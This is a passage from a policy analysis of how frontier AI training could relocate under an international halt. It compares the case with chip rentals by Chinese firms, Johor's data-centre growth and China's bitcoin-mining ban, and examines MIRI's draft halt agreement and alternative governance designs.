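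Training without Nvidia chips would take more power and money, as Huawei's own data centre in Inner Mongolia illustrates. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, its power at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion. Each unit of computing there takes about 2.6 times as much power and money as at the Malaysian site. If the chips reached 40 per cent utilisation, the site would need about six months for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost a year for 10^27, and under nine hours for 10^24. That utilisation may be optimistic, since Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented. It still expects Chinese developers to train on them, at a higher cost, when they cannot get Western ones.

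Power and buildings take the longest to put in place. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while a spyware vendor can rent an office in a week.

Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the part most like spyware. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive like the one Peter Williams used to steal Trenchant's exploits. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none could reliably stop criminal gangs or its own insiders from stealing weights.

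Stolen weights would also keep their value better than stolen exploits, because no software update can disable a copied model. Weights normally lose value as other developers train better models, which would happen much more slowly under a halt.

AI researchers can probably change countries as easily as spyware engineers, but they may not have to, because a team can run a training job over the internet from another continent. The people who maintain the machines have to be on site. DayOne, the company that owns the Malaysian site, plans to train more than 1,000 operations engineers at a new centre in the same state, according to TechNode Global. That is far more than the 40 or so people who worked at QuaDream when it closed, but the skills they need are less scarce.

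Frontier AI takes orders of magnitude more money than spyware. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while NSO's new owners bought the whole company for tens of millions. The final training run is only part of a developer's costs. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, with hardware costs spread over the hardware's useful life. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2025 was about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI, because developers run many experiments before settling on a final design.

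A team that moved only its final run would therefore leave most of its research behind. But if the halt limited only the size of single runs, the team could lawfully do many small experiments at home and go abroad only for the run that exceeded the limit. This is another reason for a halt to restrict some research as well.

### Building, renting and copying

A developer could build a data centre in a country that has not joined the halt, rent an existing one there, or take trained weights there and continue training from them. These options differ greatly in how fast they are and in whether anyone would notice.

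Building a data center abroad is the slowest and most visible way to move. In the UAE, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 are developing a site where Epoch AI recorded no computing capacity in June 2025. Epoch projected about 250,000 H100-equivalents there by December 2026 and 2 million by 2028. The capacity projected for December 2026 could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two months. During construction, the states that make the chips could refuse to deliver them. But a construction time of two years gives little protection if negotiations for a halt last just as long, because a developer that saw the halt coming could start building before anyone signed.

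Renting is much faster and already normal in the industry. Some leading developers mostly use other companies' computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent data centres in other jurisdictions to get around checks based on the location or shipment of chips. The developer would sign a contract and log in without shipping anything, much as a spyware customer logs in to a vendor's cloud server.

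One rented site could be enough. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) describes a Microsoft site in Atlanta that could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. That is nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a run like Grok 4's would have taken it about a month. The Malaysian site is now larger than the Atlanta one was then. Epoch AI lists it at 490,000 H100-equivalents in its table of large data centres and 584,000 in its directory entry. At either size, it could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in seven to nine weeks, if the chips are connected well enough to work on one model and the current users give up their capacity. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips.

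Most rentable computing belongs to companies within reach of American law. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the United States joined a halt, it could forbid them to host a banned run in any country. The other 29 per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents then in existence could still have supported about 30 simultaneous runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Much of that remainder is in the United States or China, or scattered among small sites, so the number of chips a developer could rent in a country outside the halt is much lower, though nobody has published a count.

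Copying weights reduces the amount of computing that has to move. A team that took a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP abroad and wanted to add another 10 per cent of that compute would need about 14,500 H100s for 100 days, on 20 megawatts. Under a rule that counted only new training, the run would be a tenth the size of the original. Nobody would have to steal a smaller model such as gpt-oss-120B, because OpenAI released its weights for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues put its training at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times their proposed limit.

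A team with copied weights and rented chips could resume training within weeks, about as fast as a spyware researcher can start a new company. That speed makes this route harder to stop than the construction of a new data center in the desert. But the team would still need a provider with thousands of chips that was either willing to break the halt or unaware of what the team was doing.

### What the developer and the host would gain

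A spyware vendor that loses Western customers can often find others, because many governments elsewhere also buy spyware. An AI developer that broke a halt would have a harder time commercially. The halting states would probably include its largest markets, and they could ban any model trained in violation of the halt, as well as the training itself. Investors in those states would risk penalties for financing the developer.

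These losses matter more to a developer because its costs are higher. Hutcheson argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing, citing Anthropic's expansion. But Anthropic can show investors billions of dollars in sales. A company that had moved to escape a halt would have to raise similar sums after losing most of its customers.

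Some projects would not depend on customers. A government could pay for training out of its military budget, and a rich founder might pay for it in the belief that the first company to build a far more capable system would recover any loss. The halt would make being first more attractive by stopping competitors. An ordinary company is therefore less likely to move than a spyware vendor, but a government-backed project would still have most of its reasons to continue.

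The Malaysian site cost an estimated $17.9 billion, which is a large investment for a host state. According to Fortune (2025), cheap land, plentiful energy and a government eager to develop the digital economy attracted data centres to that part of Malaysia after neighbouring Singapore stopped approving new ones. Singapore had reason to turn them away, since data centres were using 7 per cent of its electricity.

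But a state doesn't have to host forbidden training to get this investment. The same chips can run existing models for paying customers, which a halt would normally allow. A state that enforced the halt could keep the building, the jobs and its access to new chips.

Forbidden training would offer a host a more capable model than its rivals had, which permitted uses could not. This would appeal most to a state with serious military rivals, or one that expected others to cheat. Similarly, governments tolerate spyware vendors because they want the product themselves. But the host would have to weigh this benefit against the loss of chip supplies. Belfield proposes allowing only states with certified rules on frontier AI to import advanced chips. A state that already had 145,000 H100s could ignore that threat for one training run, but it would find it much harder to keep up if the next run needed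 five times as many.

### The largest project that survives

For spyware, the leakage rate is a reasonable guide to whether a control works, because total harm rises roughly with the number of sales. If controls remove 80 per cent of sales worldwide, fewer journalists and dissidents have spyware on their phones, even though some still do. A halt is different because a single system too capable to control would defeat its purpose.

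Suppose a halt suppresses 10^28 FLOP of training a year in the states that join. The table compares three invented outcomes.

| What reappears abroad because of the halt | Leakage rate | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 200 projects of 10^25 FLOP each | 20% | About half of GPT-4's |
| One project of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5% | The same as Grok 4's |
| One project of 10^27 FLOP | 10% | About the same as GPT-6 Astra's |

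The 200 small projects have the highest leakage rate but are furthest from the frontier. A single project with a quarter of their combined computing could train a model using 50 times as much computing as any one of them could. States that judged their halt by the leakage rate would rank these outcomes almost backwards.

The largest surviving project also limits how much time a halt gains. When Scher and colleagues estimate how much time a partial halt would buy, they are estimating how long the nearest remaining developer would need to catch up. A simple version of the calculation is:

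years gained = log(dangerous level ÷ largest surviving run) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Nobody knows how much training compute it would take to produce a dangerous model. As an illustration, suppose the threshold is 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and better algorithms and more chips together triple the effective compute of a project that survives the halt each year. A project that starts at 10^26 FLOP would reach the threshold in about 3.6 years, and one that starts at 10^25 in about 5.7, so making the largest project ten times smaller adds a delay of about two years. Closing 100 smaller projects would not delay reaching the threshold unless one of them would have overtaken the largest.

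The smaller projects could still matter by sharing algorithms, pooling their chips or training staff for the largest one. Less capable models can also help criminals, and that harm adds up across projects, as the harm from spyware does.

The largest projects are at least the hardest to hide. Epoch AI estimated the size of the Malaysian data centre partly from satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment. Spyware researchers have nothing comparable, and usually learn of a vendor only when its product turns up on someone's phone. But outside observers can't tell from a cooling system whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even tamper-proof power meters attached to the chips would not show what the chips are computing. Inspectors would need access to the site or its records to find that out, and in a country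 outside the agreement, only the host government could grant it.

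## Computing that has already moved under national restrictions

At least three governments have restricted computing and then seen some of it move abroad. The United States stopped sales of its best AI chips to China, and Chinese developers rented the same chips in other countries. Singapore stopped approving data centres, and builders went across the border to Malaysia. China banned bitcoin mining, and miners shipped their machines overseas. Only the first case involves AI training, but the bitcoin ban is the only one with regular figures from before and after.

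### Chinese developers and rented chips

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China. A year later it extended the controls to the slower versions Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers, and in April 2025 it restricted the H20, the last chip of this kind. These rules applied to shipments, and an investor told AFP that Nvidia chips could be in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

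Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres by late 2025. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times report, attributes this to two people with direct knowledge. The companies typically leased capacity in data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and operated. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao models were by then among the best in the world.

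Other developers turned to other countries for computing. In the summer of 2026, a White House adviser said that Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so those chips would take just over a year to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. That is enough computing for serious research, but a developer in a race would want several times as much.

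Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in the United States itself. Gardizy reports in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that American rules did not stop this, and that ByteDance was one of the companies that did it.

### How much computing they rent

The most detailed estimate, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, is that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing and rent about 1.03 million of these (37 per cent) abroad. The rented share is larger than the 904,000 that Chinese chipmakers have supplied. Smuggling may have added another 452,000. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia.

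ChinaTalk's figure for rented chips is partly guesswork. The author added up known foreign clusters, assumed a range for those with no published chip count, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered clusters. The plausible range is 600,000 to 1.8 million. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million. The lower end is what press reports suggest Chinese companies rent, and the upper end is roughly all the computing that was available to rent worldwide. King thinks the truth is probably near the lower end.

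The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented computing makes up only 23 per cent of China's total in 2026 and will make up perhaps 32 per cent in 2027. Garcia Herrero (2026) cites this estimate in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* and adds that about two thirds of the rented computing is in Southeast Asia.

None of these estimates has a matching figure from before October 2022, so nobody has measured how much difference the controls made. The best evidence on timing comes from the Financial Times, whose sources reported a steady increase in offshore training after the H20 restrictions of April 2025. Calculating a leakage rate would also require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have installed at home without the controls. The 1.03 million figure is too high to use as the numerator, because Chinese cloud companies use some of their foreign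 capacity to serve foreign customers and would have needed it even without the controls.

Southeast Asia also attracts data centres for reasons unrelated to chip controls. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that American and Chinese technology companies went there for land, electricity and a place in fast-growing digital markets. The large American cloud companies have invested more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. They can buy Nvidia's chips freely at home, so chip controls cannot explain this investment. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of the capacity now operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 per cent.

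### What stayed in China

DeepSeek trained its models in China. It had stockpiled many Nvidia chips before the bans, and Huawei stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters to help the company switch to Chinese chips. Companies also had to keep some training at home because they were not allowed to send private data abroad. For example, developers had to do any customisation that used a Chinese client's data in China. Chinese firms increasingly used domestic chips to run finished models, and their engineers mostly did not need to move.

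ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that this delay should not prevent training, and seems to be right, since Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly already training this way. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* describes more practical difficulties, such as limited allocations, queues and little freedom to customise the machines, but suggests that developers who rent enough chips may still manage without much trouble.

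### The American rule of November 2026

The United States had nearly closed this route in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have left cloud access open deliberately, because this let it see what Chinese companies were doing, preserved business for American suppliers and allowed it to threaten to cut off access later.

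By August 2026 the Commerce Department was reviewing chip rentals by Chinese firms. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* says officials were listing the countries where the firms used the chips remotely. On 15 November the department's export control bureau announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect four days later.

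According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere abroad if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers chips that a data centre first uses for other customers and later rents to Chinese ones. Separately, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

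"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Data centres that share work as one system count together. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than 50 years to complete a run like Grok 4's, but only about 39 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a halt. The American threshold can therefore obstruct frontier training, but it is too high to enforce that limit.

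Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". The US government cannot easily take back chips that are already in Johor, so it is threatening to restrict the owner's future deliveries. That is a serious threat to companies that plan to expand, but less so to those that already have all the chips they need.

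The rule may also leave a gap for chips rented out inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May that when an American company buys chips for domestic use, the sale is not an export, so BIS has few tools to restrict who rents them. The new licence requirement, as Morrison Foerster describes it, does not clearly change this. The rule makes it harder for Chinese developers to rent chips abroad, but it also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control category for model weights, the part of an AI project that is easiest to copy.

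### What happened next

A week before the rule took effect, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve chips abroad because they expected new restrictions. Developers that expected a halt would have the same reason to reserve chips early.

Afterwards, some of the capacity lost its customers. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that data centres in Asia had begun looking for American customers and that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 had fallen 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. A drop in Chinese demand would be expected to have this effect, though a few weeks of prices could reflect other things.

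The effect on Chinese models may be larger. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects the gap between releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. If computing alone limited its pace, Moonshot would be getting about half of its computing abroad. But the forecast comes from unnamed people a week after the rule took effect, and it assumes that Moonshot gets no licensed access.

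The rule's effect will be hard to isolate. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, which was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The new rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times its size. Better designs may make up for some of the lost computing.

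Malaysia had much to lose. It attracted RM123.5 billion of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Within days of the rule, it advised data centre operators not to serve seven companies on American blacklists, as CNA reported in *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Advice is weaker than a ban, and seven companies are a small part of the market. Still, Malaysia, which needs American chips, chose to help with an American restriction that it had no part in writing.

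### Singapore and Johor

In 2019 Singapore's government stopped approving new data centres because of their demand for land and electricity, though it never passed a law against them. It ended the pause in January 2022 and then let the industry grow slowly. In July 2023 it chose four operators to build a total of about 80 megawatts under stricter efficiency standards. Projects approved before the pause could still open, and by 2024 the city had more than 1,400 megawatts of capacity, according to its regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority.

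Across the strait, Johor had about 10 megawatts of data center capacity in 2021. By 2024 it had more than 1,300, according to DC Byte, a company that tracks the industry. The later figure overstates what was running because it includes sites still planned or under construction, but many of the plans were real. DayOne's 473-megawatt site alone equals about a third of Singapore's total capacity in 2024.

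| | Before or during the pause | After the pause |
|---|---|---|
| New capacity Singapore approved | None from 2019 to January 2022 | About 80 MW in July 2023 |
| Singapore's total capacity | No comparable figure | More than 1,400 MW in 2024 |
| Johor's total capacity | About 10 MW in 2021 | More than 1,300 MW in 2024, including planned sites |

Singapore's pause on approving data centres probably started Johor's growth. But two years in, Johor still had almost no capacity, and most of its growth came after Singapore had begun approving data centres again. By then the AI boom had increased demand everywhere, and Chinese companies were looking for Nvidia chips outside China. Garcia Herrero notes that DayOne and another large operator, Bridge, are tied to China mainly through ByteDance. Some of Johor's capacity is therefore due to American chip controls as much as to Singapore's pause.

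The boom was also so large that the pause is unlikely to have caused all of it. Singapore would have had to almost double its capacity within a few years to host everything that companies built or planned in Johor, and it had imposed the pause because it was short of land and power.

The existing data centres stayed in Singapore. The government mainly wanted to limit the use of land and electricity in Singapore, so companies building in Johor instead did not undermine that aim. Countries that joined a halt, by contrast, would gain little if the same dangerous model were trained in a data centre a few kilometres across the border.

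### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess numbers until one number meets a condition, and the miner who finds it first receives new bitcoin. The worldwide rate of guessing is called the hashrate. On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on mining. Provinces closed mines over the following weeks, and in September central government agencies confirmed a nationwide ban.

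The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of the hashrate from the locations of machines connected to several large mining pools, which combine the work of many miners.

| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46.0% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
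| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share of mining had fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the national ban. Mining was already growing in the United States and Kazakhstan, where miners could find cheap power and, in the United States, investors. Comparing 2019 with late 2021 would therefore overstate the ban's effect.

The shares also make the initial move look larger than it was, because the whole network shrank. The Cambridge researchers found that the global hashrate fell 38 per cent in June 2021 and then rose 20 per cent over July and August, which left it at about 74 per cent of its earlier level. If the network before the ban is 100 units, China lost 46. By the end of August, the United States had gone from about 17 units to 26, Kazakhstan from 8 to 13, and all other countries together from 29 to 35. Mining outside China had therefore grown by about 20 units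 against the 46 lost, a leakage rate of at most 44 per cent, and less if some miners outside China would have expanded anyway.

By January 2022 the global hashrate was above its level before the ban, because mining had grown in other countries and reappeared in China. Bitcoin's design encourages this replacement because the network pays out a roughly fixed number of new bitcoin each day. When Chinese miners switched off, everyone else's share rose, so foreign miners could profit from the ban without buying any of the Chinese miners' machines.

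### The mining that came back

China's recorded share was zero in July and August 2021. In September it jumped to 22 per cent, making China the second-largest mining country again. Nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped, and had used foreign proxy services to hide their location until they felt safer. They said hidden miners relied on small, scattered sites and on electricity from outside the main grid.

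If so, the summer figures understate mining in China and count some machines there as foreign, and some of the apparent relocation was only a change of internet address. The researchers had already warned that proxies probably inflated the shares of Germany and Ireland, where they knew of no large mines.

Kazakhstan later lost some of the mining it had gained. The new mines strained a power system that was already short of electricity, and in January 2022 the grid operator cut off supply to miners. A government can welcome a restricted industry and then change its mind within a year once it sees the problems the industry causes. The companies that made the mining machines were mostly Chinese and remained so.

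### What carries over to frontier training

The three cases differ from one another, and from a halt, in who imposed the restriction and what had to move.

| | Rented chips | Johor | Bitcoin mining | Frontier training under a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who restricted it | A foreign supplier | The home government | The home government | The home government, with others |
| What it restricted | Chip exports | New buildings | The activity itself | The activity itself |
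| What moved | The work, over the internet | New construction | Existing machines | Probably the work first |
| Fast links between machines | Needed for training | Depends on the use | Not needed | Needed |
| Time before it resumed | As long as it takes to sign a lease | Years | Weeks or months | Weeks if chips are available to rent |

Renting chips abroad is the closest precedent for moving AI training under a halt. It shows that developers can train leading models in another country without moving their staff or owning a data centre there, and that they will do so when the best chips are available only abroad. But these developers had their own government's approval. Beijing wanted the models, so it had no reason to prosecute Alibaba for training one in Malaysia. Washington also allowed the practice, or at least did not stop it, until November 2026. The case is therefore weak evidence of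 whether a company would defy a ban in its own country, or whether Malaysia would accept a project that both China and the United States had outlawed.

Johor is weaker evidence, but it shows that restricting construction in one place can help a neighbour develop an industry large enough to host frontier training runs. The industry took several years to grow, and nobody involved was breaking a rule.

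Bitcoin mining is the closest legal parallel to a halt, because China banned the activity itself. China has strong control over its companies and power grid but still could not keep mining near zero, and other countries soon made up for the mining it did stop. However, each mining machine can work alone, so an owner can split 100 machines between two warehouses and lose almost nothing. Chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, which is much harder across scattered warehouses. Miners also earn money while their machines run, whereas a training run may earn nothing until it is complete.

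The hidden mines are a stronger warning for AI if a halt's limit is low enough to ban smaller training runs. A site big enough for a run like Grok 4's would be hard to disguise, but a run of 10^24 FLOP would fit in the kind of small site that Chinese miners hid.

The November rule will provide better evidence on what host countries do. Data centre operators in Malaysia and Thailand must soon decide whether to apply for a licence, drop their Chinese tenants or risk losing future chips. Much of Southeast Asia's computing is committed to Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so dropping them would be expensive. If most operators drop them anyway, that would suggest that controlling the chip supply can restrict training even in countries that never agreed to restrict it.

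## How halt proposals treat countries and people outside them

A coordinated halt would put many more countries in the position of Malaysia and Thailand, facing a rule they did not write. A treaty does not bind states that have not joined it, so its members would have to persuade those states not to train frontier models, deny them the means to do so, or stop them by force. The most detailed halt proposal, which Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025, includes all three approaches.

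### What the draft agreement does

The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Article IV limits new training runs to 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

The limit on further training deals with models whose weights have already been copied. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Members of the agreement could not recall those files, but they could forbid anyone from training the models much further.

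The limit on further training would be hard to enforce. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, they would reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks, so a small team could break the limit without owning enough chips to be monitored.

The other articles that matter most to outsiders are these:

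| Article | Rule for members | Effect on a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| I | Help, or do not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent superintelligence in non-party states | Members may not shield it |
| V | Within 120 days, move all larger groups of chips into declared, monitored sites | It cannot secretly rent large numbers of chips from members |
| VI | Normally refuse to supply non-parties with AI chips or the tools to make them | It has to rely on the chips it has or can make |
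| VIII | Do not fund, host, teach, equip or otherwise assist banned research | It gets no lawful help from members |
| XII | Use "protective actions" against dangerous projects, as a last resort | It risks sabotage or attack |
| XV | Give 12 months' notice before leaving, and hand over or disable chips and chipmaking tools | A former member starts with no large stock of chips |

Under Article VI, members would also need permission to send non-parties chips that aren't for AI, if those chips are made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Manufacturers have used this technology for more than a decade in products such as phones and cars, so staying out of the agreement could hurt a country's whole electronics industry.

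Protective actions would normally come after trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member could then sabotage a project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The member would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

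Article II makes such action easy to justify on paper, because it presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. That would include a non-party training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. Article XII requires any response to be necessary and proportionate, and no sensible government would bomb a data centre over a model weaker than ones anybody can download. But the draft lets the state that wants to act make the first judgement about whether its response is justified.

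The draft also gives states reasons to join. Members could keep running existing models on monitored chips and would normally be allowed to buy new chips. In a follow-up post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds access to the coalition's computing for beneficial uses, technical help for poorer countries, and import bans on AI services from non-parties. The United States and China would fund the regular budget, at least at first, which would remove one reason for small states to stay out.

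### What could go wrong outside the agreement

The most obvious danger is that a non-party builds superintelligence itself. The team's post also lists less direct ones:

- Members could secretly move forbidden research to a non-party.
- A few researchers could emigrate and greatly strengthen a project there.
- Non-parties could improve algorithms and chips until a dangerous run needed much less hardware.
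- The cost of monitoring outsiders could discourage small countries from joining.
- Companies outside could undercut those inside, which would then lobby their governments against joining.
- A member that doubted it could stop an outside project might abandon the halt and race.

Under a halt, developers could run foreign companies from home, and researchers could move abroad. Both have close parallels in the spyware trade. FinFisher's managers allegedly ran foreign companies from Munich, and Israeli researchers took their skills to Spain. A single project that escaped a halt could also persuade everyone else to stop complying. That risk has no parallel in the spyware trade, because a government can keep its export controls and still get some benefit from them after a vendor moves abroad.

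### Two other designs

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check each country's rules on frontier AI, and members would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to countries that failed the check. A country that later complied could apply again. Belfield wants to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers with weak rules. The restriction would be much narrower than Article VI, since Belfield and co-authors estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are of this kind.

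Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a third design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies. Other states would refuse goods from uncertified jurisdictions if AI had been used to produce them, and could also refuse to export AI chips to those jurisdictions. Applying these trade bans could be a condition of certification, so each newly certified jurisdiction would add to the pressure on the rest.

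| | MIRI draft | Secure Chips Agreement | Jurisdictional certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training by members | Banned | Allowed under approved rules | Allowed under approved rules |
| Who decides whether a state complies | The United States and China | An international agency | An international organisation |
| Main pressure on outsiders | Loss of chips, sanctions, force | Loss of the best chips | Loss of export markets, possibly of chips |

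States could turn either Belfield's or Trager's design into a halt by making a ban on frontier training a condition of approval. The import ban would then work even against a developer that already had all the chips it needed, because it would reduce what the developer could earn. It would do little against a government that trained a model for its own army rather than for sale.

### How much computing a coalition would hold

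A coalition of the United States and China would hold roughly four fifths of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimated that five American companies held 71 per cent at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's figures imply that China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home, or 12 per cent of a world total of 15 million. Together, these shares come to 83 per cent. The two estimates may not describe the same month, and China's share would be lower if ChinaTalk's is the later one. But the sum also leaves out American owners outside the five largest.

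It also counts chips by owner, and some of the American companies' chips are in third countries. A host government determined to carry out a forbidden training run could seize the data center that holds them, regardless of what the US government told the owner.

The remaining 17 per cent was still about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for 17 simultaneous runs the size of Grok 4's. The world total has since roughly tripled. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger from hidden chips depends on how many there are, which can grow even as their share of the total falls.

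### Would the spyware vendors' methods work?

A spyware vendor in the EU needs only one lenient licensing office. The MIRI draft largely closes this route, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in any member country. Under Belfield's design, national regulators would still authorise training, so a developer could look for the most lenient one and hope the international agency was slow to notice. Trager's design would penalise the whole country for a lenient regulator. That gives its government a strong reason to enforce the rules, but officials might hesitate to decertify a large trading partner.

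Weak enforcement by members is harder to prevent. When the European Parliament investigated spyware exports, national authorities declined to answer many of its questions. Under the draft, a member would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of being told to, up to 20 times a year. However, these inspections would need the agreement of the Executive Council, where the first two members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites or an ally's, although the other would keep watching with its own intelligence services.

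A related MIRI text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, proposes a council of 15 states that would approve inspections by majority vote. Neither power could then block an inspection on its own, which would make the inspections more credible but the treaty harder for both to accept.

Enforcement would also take longer than the draft allows. Article V gives members 120 days to find and consolidate every group of more than 16 H100s. But under the timetable in the draft's appendix, authorities would register groups of 10,000 on the first day, groups of 100 by day 100, and groups of 16 only in the second year. This delay matters more for training runs just above 10^24 FLOP, which need only a few hundred chips, than for the largest runs.

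Shell companies would be less useful to AI developers than they were to Intellexa. Members would register chips by location and serial number where possible, so a developer that changed its name would still have the same monitored chips. Article VIII also covers a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, so splitting the work among affiliates would not make it legal if all three countries were members.

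Intermediaries could still move the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Belfield proposes recording every transfer and holding the last registered owner responsible for a missing chip, so a reseller could no longer claim not to know where it went. But if that reseller was a shell company that had since dissolved, nobody would be left to punish. Random audits and chips that can confirm their own location would help more, but most chips now in use were not built to confirm their location.

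### Researchers who emigrate

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. A group this small is relatively easy to track, but a country outside the agreement would also need to recruit only a few of its members.

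The draft does not forbid researchers to move to a country that has not joined. Article IX suggests interviewing those who have worked on restricted topics, monitoring where they are employed and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. These measures could reveal that someone had moved, but would not bring that person back.

The follow-up post goes further, describing duties that "travel with people and organizations" and make it unlawful to assist banned research "anywhere". Article VIII does not contain the word "anywhere", and it addresses member states rather than individuals. To prosecute an emigrant, the home country would need a criminal law that applied to its citizens abroad. Even then, it could arrest them only if they came home or visited a country willing to hand them over. Such a law would still reach further than the Israeli and EU rules on spyware know-how.

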